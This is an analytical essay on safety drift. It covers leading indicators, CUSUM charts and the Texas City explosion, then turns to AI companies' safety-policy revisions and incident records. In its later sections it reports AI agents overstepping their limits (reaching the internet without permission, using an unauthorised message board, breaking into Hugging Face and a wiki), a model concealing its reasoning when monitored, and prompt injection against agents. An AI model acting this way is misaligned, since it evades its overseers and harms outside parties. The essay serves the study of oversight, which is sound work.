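The explosion led to API RP 754, an American industry standard for refineries and chemical plants, which was first published in 2010 and reached its third edition in 2021. It sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for national public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for use inside a plant, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The examples below apply the tiers to events at Texas City that predate the standard.

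| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or of large amounts | The furnace pipe that burst in March 2004 and caused $30 million of fire damage |
| 2 | Smaller releases | A leak that staff contained quickly |
| 3 | Demands on safeguards and departures from safe limits | Pressure in the tower high enough to open its relief valves |
| 4 | Whether people are doing the work that keeps the plant safe | Overdue repairs and unfinished actions from accident investigations |

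The lower tiers are useful because their events are more common. If a plant has one Tier 1 event every few years, its managers cannot tell from that count whether it is getting safer, but there may be enough Tier 3 events to show a trend within months. But Tier 4 figures are a less direct measure of harm, and a plant can be dangerous even when all its paperwork is complete.

Leveson has proposed another kind of leading indicator, in which staff check during operation whether each assumption behind a safety analysis still holds. A false assumption counts as a warning even if nothing has gone wrong. At Texas City, reviewers had marked overfilling the tower as not credible, but the start-up data showed that operators often ran the tower without knowing how much liquid was in it. Anyone who compared the two would have had grounds to reopen the analysis years before the accident.

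### Four measures of distance

The simplest measure is the remaining margin, which is the limit minus the current value. If a reactor has a limit of 180°C and runs at 170°C, its margin is 10 degrees. Engineers should also compare the margin with how much the value normally varies. Ten degrees is plenty if the temperature varies by one degree, but not if it varies by eight.

Time to violation is the margin divided by the speed at which the system approaches the limit. If the reactor's average temperature rises by half a degree a month, it will reach 180°C in 20 months. If the cooling fails and the temperature rises by two degrees a minute, it will get there in five minutes. A manager needs the first figure to plan a review and the second to decide how early an alarm has to sound.

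Some requirements involve a sequence of events, and engineers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "within ten minutes". A signed robustness score measures how comfortably a system met such a requirement. It is positive if the system met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size shows by how much. For a warehouse vehicle that must always stay at least 1 metre from people, the score over a shift is

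*s* = min over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 1)

where *d*(*t*) is the distance to the nearest person at time *t*. A closest approach of 1.4 metres gives a score of +0.4, and one of 0.8 metres gives −0.2.

The score is more useful when the requirement has several parts. Suppose that whenever the reactor goes above 175°C, it must fall to 170°C or less within ten minutes. The score for each such moment is 170 minus the lowest temperature in the next ten minutes. If the worst scores in three successive months are +4, +2 and +0.5, a pass/fail record shows three passes, but the scores show that the reactor is recovering less well each month. However, each monthly score describes only the worst moment, so a month with one near miss can score the same as a month with a hundred.

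Extreme value statistics uses all the narrow escapes to estimate how often a worse event will happen. The analyst chooses a threshold and records how far each near miss went past it. For a high enough threshold, the chance that a near miss goes at least *y* past it is approximately

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets the typical size of the excess and *ξ* sets how quickly large ones become rare. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

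Suppose the vehicle comes within 1 metre of someone in 2% of encounters, and on average goes 0.15 metres past that threshold. A collision means going the full metre past it. With *ξ* at zero, the chance that a near miss is a collision is e^(−1/0.15), or about 0.13%, which gives one collision in 39,000 encounters. If the average excess grows to 0.20 metres, the estimate becomes one in 7,400. The risk has risen fivefold, although the number of near misses is the same and nobody has been hit.

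The estimate is very sensitive to *ξ*, the shape of the curve. With *σ* at 0.15, raising *ξ* from zero to 0.1 gives one collision in about 8,300 encounters, and lowering it to −0.1 gives one in about three million. With 200 near misses, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.07, so an analyst could not rule out either value. The method also assumes that collisions develop in the same way as near misses. It is therefore better for showing whether the risk is rising than for estimating how large it is.

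### Detecting a slow shift

Measurements vary from day to day, so staff need a rule for telling a real shift from noise. A common one is the three-sigma chart, which gives an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the normal average. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*.

This chart detects sudden large changes quickly but small ones slowly. After the average shifts by one standard deviation, each reading has about a 2.3% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection takes 44 readings on average and more than 100 about one time in ten.

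A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures. The formula for upward movement in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* is

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

where *y*ᵢ is the latest reading's distance above the normal average, in standard deviations. The chart gives an alarm when *C* exceeds a chosen value, *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary noise from building up. Setting it to half the shift that matters gives the fastest detection of that shift for a given rate of false alarms, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains.

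Suppose *k* is 0.5, *h* is 5, and the next eight readings are 0.8, 1.5, 0.4, 2.1, 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.0 standard deviations above normal. None reaches three. The running total goes 0.3, 1.3, 1.2, 2.8, 3.5, 3.9, 4.9 and 5.4, so the eighth reading triggers the alarm.

The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm with those settings, as calculated by JMP, a maker of statistical software.

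| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart and gives fewer false alarms. This matters most where readings are rare. Texas City's tower had about four start-ups a year, so with one reading per start-up, the three-sigma chart would have taken more than 11 years to detect such a shift and the CUSUM chart less than three.

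These figures assume that readings are independent and that the average shifts once and stays at its new level. Real drift may build up gradually, which takes longer to detect. More charts also produce more false alarms. A plant with 50 independent CUSUM charts, each updated daily, would get a false alarm about every nine days. Staff must calculate the normal average from a fixed reference period, not from recent readings.

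A control chart also does not measure distance to a limit. It may raise an alarm over harmless movement far from the limit, and it will raise none for an optimiser that has worked right at its limit since the first day. Supervisors therefore need to see the margin to the limit alongside the chart.

### Separating movement of the system from movement of the limit

A margin can shrink because the system moved closer to the limit or because somebody tightened the limit. It can also grow while the system gets worse, if somebody loosens the limit. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes a monitoring program, called an observer, that distinguishes changes in the system from changes in the limit.

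The main example concerns retries. When one part of an online service calls another and gets no answer, it can try again. A retry may rescue the call, but it adds work, so operators limit the share of attempts that are retries. If that share is *r* and the limit is *ρ*, the margin is *m* = *ρ* − *r*, and any change in it splits into two parts:

Δ*m* = Δ*ρ* − Δ*r*

Suppose the limit rises from 20% to 30% while retries rise from 15% to 22%. The formula shows that the margin grew from 5 points to 8 because the limit rose by 10 points, even though the service itself got 7 points worse.

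Krasnovsky tested the observer on eight recorded runs of a demonstration shopping service with scripted faults. In two of the runs, one group of calls had 100 first attempts and 20 retries, a retry share of 16.67% against a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and risen to it in the other, so the first was moving away from the limit and the second toward it. A dashboard showing only the current value would not have shown this difference.

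The observer also calculates how far the service could continue in its latest direction before reaching a limit. For the run with rising retries, this distance was 1.394. When Krasnovsky cut the limit to 20%, the distance fell to 0.193, although the service had not changed. The service was making 0.2 retries for each first attempt, so retries would have had to grow fivefold to reach the old limit of one per first attempt, but only by 25% to reach the new one. The distance is proportional to the logarithm of this growth and does not measure how soon it might happen.

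Engineers keep splitting, merging and replacing the parts of a software service that the monitor counts, a difficulty that a reactor does not have. Krasnovsky compared the observer with a version that kept the original list of parts, which could make only 129 of 362 assessments and was wrong 48 times about whether the service was within its limit. With an up-to-date list, the observer made 304 assessments, all correct. A simpler monitor that tracked only retry shares did equally well with the same list, so the improvement came from keeping the list current, not from the more elaborate mathematics.

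Monitoring log-ratios may help detect drift. In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky gradually moved processing power between 11 software components in 250 runs, each paired with a run in which nothing moved. Two control charts monitored each component's share of the processing, one using the raw shares and the other using the logarithms of their ratios. Both detected every change. The log-ratio chart was earlier in 207 of the 250 pairs, tied in 40 and later in three, with an average lead of about 50 seconds. It also gave nine false alarms, against six for the raw-share chart. With a stricter threshold, it gave six and its lead fell to about 39 seconds.

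None of this shows that the observer prevents failures. The retry limits were administrative choices, and Krasnovsky has not linked crossing them to service failure. No one has tested whether services continue in the direction the observer projects. Krasnovsky cites a system called DriftGuard-SLA, in which earlier intervention came with an inconclusive reduction in the time spent in violation. The observer gives Rasmussen's map some of the units it lacked, but only for movement that software can count, and it does not measure the commercial pressures behind that movement.

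### Drift away from a safety case

Denney and Pai measure distance as a change in risk. Each of their indicators combines a metric, a threshold and an exposure, as in "no more than two failures in ten taxi operations". They feed the results into the risk calculation behind the safety case, then divide the new risk by the approved risk. A ratio above 1 means the risk has risen, and a ratio that keeps climbing is a sign of practical drift.

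The example uses invented numbers for the self-steering aircraft described earlier. One safeguard switches off the camera-based steering when it goes wrong, and it worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Operators then delayed the switch-off, and over the next ten operations the safeguard failed its original standard four times. Combining the tests with the new results gives (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 71%. Together with new evidence that the runway markings were obscured more often, this raises the estimated chance of leaving the runway by a factor of 1.49, from 0.0016% to 0.0024%, which is still in the official "low" risk category.

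If operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate rises to 0.024%, or 15 times the approved risk, which breaks the safety target.

The calculation works only if staff keep counting failures against the original requirement. If they relaxed the definition of a failure along with the safeguard, the four failures might disappear from the data and the ratio would not rise.

Ten operations are also too few for a reliable alarm. If a safeguard still worked 75% of the time, the example threshold of more than two failures in ten operations would give a false alarm about 47% of the time. A threshold of four or more failures would still give one 22% of the time. An operator should collect more data before concluding that the safeguard has deteriorated, and can restore the original setting in the meantime.

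### What the measurements can miss

All these methods measure the distance to a written limit, and the true boundary may be closer. Where nobody knows the boundary, staff can still look for signs that the system is moving toward it, such as slower recoveries, safeguards operating more often, or movement away from tested conditions. These signs justify caution, but nobody should convert them into a precise distance.

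The instruments may also be wrong. Dobbe, drawing on Leveson, says that controlling a system requires being able to tell what state it is in. At 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the Texas City explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control-room display showed 7.9 feet. When a gap in its data prevents Krasnovsky's observer from matching the old parts to the new ones, it sensibly withholds an assessment. Similarly, a chart should never show a missing reading as a steady one.

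Drift can also happen along a dimension that nobody measures. One remedy is to ask the people who do the work. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees at Texas City and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The survey pointed to a danger that the injury rate did not reflect, although a survey cannot locate a boundary.

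Rewarding an indicator creates another problem, because people can improve the number without improving safety. At Texas City, an audit found that only 25% of operators in the unit that exploded had received yearly appraisals, although the performance records of the person responsible for the appraisals showed 100%. A 2005 business plan for the refinery warned that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", so reported incidents could have fallen without any drop in actual incidents if staff had become more afraid to report them.

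Dropping the reward does not solve this. The refinery's rate of completing safety actions fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible said it had been falling since BP removed the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have encouraged useful work, hasty box-ticking or both, and we cannot tell which from the completion rate. A company that pays for completed actions should have an independent inspector check a random sample of them. It should not pay for low numbers of reported near misses, since the easiest way to earn that money is to stop reporting them.

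### Alarms with an action and a name

An alarm has to sound early enough for people to respond. The gap between the alarm setting and the limit should be at least the fastest plausible speed of approach multiplied by the time people need, plus an allowance for measurement error. In the reactor example, suppose the temperature can rise by 2 degrees a minute, staff need 4 minutes to notice, decide and act, and the thermometer can be off by 1 degree. The alarm then has to be set at least 9 degrees below the limit, at 171°C or lower.

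The reactor normally runs at 170°C, but its temperature is rising by half a degree a month, so in two months the alarm will sound during normal operation. People will then be tempted to ignore the alarm or raise its setting. At Texas City, the high-level alarm was on for an average of more than two and a half hours per start-up, so operators could hardly have taken it as a sign of anything unusual. A second alarm on the slow trend, such as one based on a CUSUM chart, gives staff time to deal with the cause before the temperature reaches the first alarm's setting.

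Each threshold also needs an action that staff agree on in advance, as flight-test crews do. For a tower like the one at Texas City, the list might look like this:

| Threshold | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The level goes above the gauge's range | Stop the feed until a second instrument confirms the level | Control-room operator |
| The pressure reaches the relief valves' setting | Stop the start-up and report a near miss | Shift supervisor |
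| The CUSUM for time spent in high-level alarm passes 5 | Find the cause before the next start-up | Process engineer |
| An assumption in the hazard analysis proves false | Suspend any approval that depends on it | Owner of the analysis |
| A critical instrument is faulty or gives no reading | Do not start up until it works | Maintenance manager |

Applying the last row would have stopped the fatal start-up, because managers already knew that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass and a pressure valve were malfunctioning, and nobody had repaired them.

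The plant should replace each job title with a person's name and add a deputy for every shift. The named person must be able to take the action without asking anyone whose bonus depends on production. If neither responds by a set deadline, the system should automatically move to its safe state, where it has one. Anyone who overrides an alarm should record the reason, and a second override for the same reason should go to someone outside the unit. A few times a year, someone should send a false reading through the system without warning the staff and time how long the named person takes to act.

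## Judging whether AI developers and users are drifting

The methods in the last section depend on counting something, but nobody can directly measure how careful an AI company is. Outsiders have to judge from its published policies, its incident reports and what its staff say, and these can all look much the same whether the company is drifting or learning.

### The argument that AI companies are drifting

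Barkett and colleagues argue that the way AI companies work makes drift likely. They compare them with NASA before Challenger, Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where part of a reactor's core melted in 1979. They describe four mechanisms, which can operate even in an organisation that completes every safety process it has:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies compete with one another, and the United States and China compete over AI as a matter of national security.
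- False assurance from success leads a company to treat each release without a disaster as proof that both the model and its tests were sound.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, without anyone hiding anything. Operators at Three Mile Island routinely dealt with small faults informally, so what they knew did not reach people with the authority to act.
- Weakened oversight leaves the company checking itself. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI companies mostly write and enforce their own safety policies.

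Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and accept that such cases cannot show how often these mechanisms end in failure. They also admit that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned, companies have revised their policies, and models have passed tests and then misbehaved, but all of this could also happen at companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

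AI companies are more open about their risks than NASA or Boeing were. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Barkett and colleagues argue, however, that awareness does not prevent drift if the incentives and reporting lines stay the same. The shuttle records support this, since NASA's engineers knew about the O-ring erosion for years.

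They propose a partial test. A company that is learning should revise its policies in response to new safety information, while one that is normalising deviance should revise them in response to competitive events, such as a rival's release. The latter's policies should also become more permissive over time and rely more on clauses that adjust to competitors.

### The policy revisions

Most of the revisions below come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Constantin reported the August change in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

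| Date | Change | Explanation or condition the company gave | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthened the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety buffer | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing, and nobody could predict the buffer reliably | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them | The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk | Looser |
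| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer required its stricter security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and outsiders were more likely to trick it into helping them | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stopped promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals did, and introduced public safety goals and regular risk reports | One company cannot control the total risk | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
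| April 2026 | Anthropic let its Long Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None in the changelog | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic ruled that AI has not crossed its automated-research threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes | Progress would then probably continue at the same rate, not accelerate | Looser |
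| August 2026 | OpenAI began rewriting its framework and added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20% | Its Astra model was close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks | Tighter monitoring |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI cut its frontier training off from the live internet | A research model had reached the internet | Tighter |

OpenAI's two changes in 2026 followed safety information. Anthropic's February revision fits the competitive explanation better, and the company was fairly open about this. It described a "collective action problem" in which a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. It added that this had not yet happened, which means it relaxed the promise in anticipation of competition.

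Anthropic (2026) also gave a reason based on evidence in its announcement. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. This is real safety information, and Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. But uncertainty about the tests is a reason for more caution or better tests, and it does not explain why a company should stop promising to act alone. That decision depended more on the company's other two reasons: slow government action and safeguards that might be impossible for one company to provide.

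Critics and defenders disagree about how much version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Karnofsky is right about the wording, but this means the old limit was weaker than many readers thought, and using the escape clause still changed the policy.

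The new policy has two firm commitments to delay a highly capable model. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. The other applies if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety case. Neither applies in a close race with one careless rival, when competitive pressure would be strongest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that is a weaker commitment.

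This also fits the prediction about clauses that adjust to competitors. In October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards because of a rival's behaviour. By February 2026, a rival's behaviour determined when the company's firmest commitments applied.

Anthropic did make the change in public. It said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy. JPMorgan, by contrast, kept its risk limit and changed how it measured risk.

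### Limits that move as they begin to bind

Several of the changes in the table came when a limit was about to affect the company, which suggests an explanation that the proposed test leaves out. Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied it. On 10 February 2026, it said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced the policy, explaining that it wanted to do so before its models reached the higher levels. OpenAI started its rewrite as Astra approached a threshold.

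As a limit starts to bind, there is more to gain from relaxing it, so the pressure to relax it grows. An innocent explanation for changes made at that point is that people find out what a rule requires when they first have to follow it. If that were the whole explanation, some of the changes should tighten the limit. OpenAI's new monitoring tightened one, but Anthropic's change in May 2025 did not.

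The October 2024 revision is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the required buffer. The new policy then allowed more time and removed the buffer. Changing a rule to match what people already do is one of the signs of drift found in the shuttle files. But the delay was small, Anthropic reported it voluntarily, and its argument that rushing tests makes them worse is reasonable.

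Dates alone are poor evidence that competition prompted a policy revision, because competitive events are common. Suppose that rivals make 20 major releases a year, on random dates. The chance that at least one falls within the 30 days before a given revision is 1 − e^(−20 × 30/365), or about 81%. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, so we would expect six or seven of those revisions to come within 30 days after a rival's release even if the company ignored its rivals. The stated reasons and the direction of each change are more informative, although companies choose which reasons to publish.

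### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Incident records can show how a company treats a warning before it knows the outcome. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during an evaluation. The company had several earlier signs that something was wrong, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*:

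- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board, and judged that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, an outage on the message board led OpenAI to open a security incident.
- On 11 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening.

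The company later wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". That is a judgement in hindsight, and the staff on duty in June may have correctly dismissed hundreds of other alerts. But the problem in May was clear without hindsight, because some agents had crossed a written limit by reaching the internet.

Whether this was drift depends partly on what the staff on duty in June knew. If they had heard about the sighting in May and treated the message board as familiar, their decision resembles NASA's habit of accepting damage that was within its experience. If they had not heard, structural secrecy is the better explanation. It could also have been a single wrong decision by tired or busy people, which would be neither drift nor structural secrecy.

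A New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), provides evidence of production pressure. Months before the intrusion, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The journalists saw the messages, which makes this much better evidence than a general claim that AI companies are in a race. However, it concerns only two employees at one company and shows little about how OpenAI handled other warnings.

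Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the management chain under pressure to release. At OpenAI, such a rule would have required someone other than the executives facing the deadline to consider the two emails.

OpenAI also confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. This is ordinary rather than structural secrecy, because people inside the company had the information and outsiders did not. It still weakens oversight, since regulators and rivals cannot learn from an event they have not heard about.

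The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), so the widely reported claim should not count for much as a sign of drift.

### Pauses and published investigations

OpenAI paused training and published its findings after the intrusion, whereas a company that was simply drifting would probably have played it down and carried on. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 28 July that the attack had forced it to pause model training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and delayed the release of Astra. On 26 August it published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), together with a technical report that listed the missed signals.

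OpenAI also invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to investigate. That counts only partly against the charge of weak oversight. The three had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts containing over a million messages, or at least 55,000 messages per person per day. They had to rely on one of the models involved in the incident for much of the reading. OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, and it confined them to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded the sighting in May, one of the most useful events for judging whether the company had been drifting.

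The pause in September is stronger evidence of learning. In May and June, OpenAI staff saw agents break similar rules but let the work continue. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, which was a much smaller event than the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI responded by stopping its most important work, training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it now wants common rules so that a company that holds back does not lose ground. Anthropic made much the same argument in February when it withdrew its promise to act alone.

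OpenAI's release of Astra between the two pauses complicates this favourable account. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards. It released the model two days later. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) points out that OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew people were watching. OpenAI had just missed several warnings, and any warnings from Astra would be harder to read. The disclosure and the extra safeguards count in OpenAI's favour, but the decision to release Astra shows that the company was still under commercial pressure.

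In Cook and Rasmussen's model, a drifting organisation also tightens its rules after an accident, at least until things are quiet again. OpenAI's new rules were only weeks old in November 2026. A better test will be whether the company still stops for a minor breach after a year without a serious one.

### Drift, or a precaution that was never there

AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as failures of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend, while security specialists have mostly blamed a lack of basic precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see merit in both explanations but put more weight on the lack of precautions. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and they admit that they had been too confident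 that companies would use those methods.

OpenAI's own view has moved in the other direction. The company explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, "drift" may be the wrong word for part of what happened, because a company cannot drift away from a precaution it never took. OpenAI's agents may instead have become more capable while its containment stayed about as strong as before. The boundary of safe operation would then have moved toward the company, much as heavier loads moved it toward the crew of the Herald. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had hacked real systems during tests, which fits an industry-wide lag in containment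 better than declining standards at one company.

The distinction affects the remedy because a company that has drifted can go back to its old standard, but one that never had an adequate standard has to create one and then keep raising it as its models improve. Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, so that the companies adopt existing control methods.

They are also somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This gives companies a chance to learn from small failures. But OpenAI had three such chances between late May and early July, and none prevented the attack, so early visibility is useful only if somebody has the duty and authority to stop.

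### People who supervise AI agents

The same question applies to people who use AI agents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length a 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies increasingly let the output of language models trigger real actions, although the models do not reliably follow instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Usually nothing goes wrong, so people relax their checks or stop making them. Rehberger writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

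The reasoning is sound. By the 3/*n* bound, an agent that has completed 300 tasks without harm could still cause harm in up to one task in 100. And if nobody has attacked the agent yet, its record provides almost no evidence of how it will respond to an attack.

The behavioural evidence on whether users relax their oversight is mixed. Anthropic's 2026 data on its coding agent show that experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step, as Rehberger would expect, but they also interrupt it more often. They may have moved from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which could be a sensible adaptation. People who keep using an agent may also have been more skilled or more trusting from the start, which weakens the comparison.

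Neither rate measures how well people supervise. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A new user is asked to approve each action, gets bored and catches five of the harmful ones. An experienced user approves nothing in advance but interrupts 40 times and catches seven. The experienced user supervises better, despite a much lower approval rate. But if most of the 40 interruptions had been about style and only two had stopped a harmful action, the experienced user would have supervised worse than the new user, with the same approval and interruption rates as before.

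An employer can test how closely staff check an agent's work by planting harmless mistakes in it and counting how many they catch. If they catch 14 out of 20 at first and 8 out of 20 six months later, their attention may be slipping. A sample that small could mislead, so the employer should pool results from several teams. Some of the planted mistakes should resemble an attack.

Stepping in also works only while there is still time to prevent or undo the harm. A user can undo a bad edit but can't take back a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. Users can reasonably stop approving each step of work they can reverse, but they should keep approving actions such as deleting records, sending data or spending money, however long the agent has gone without a mistake.
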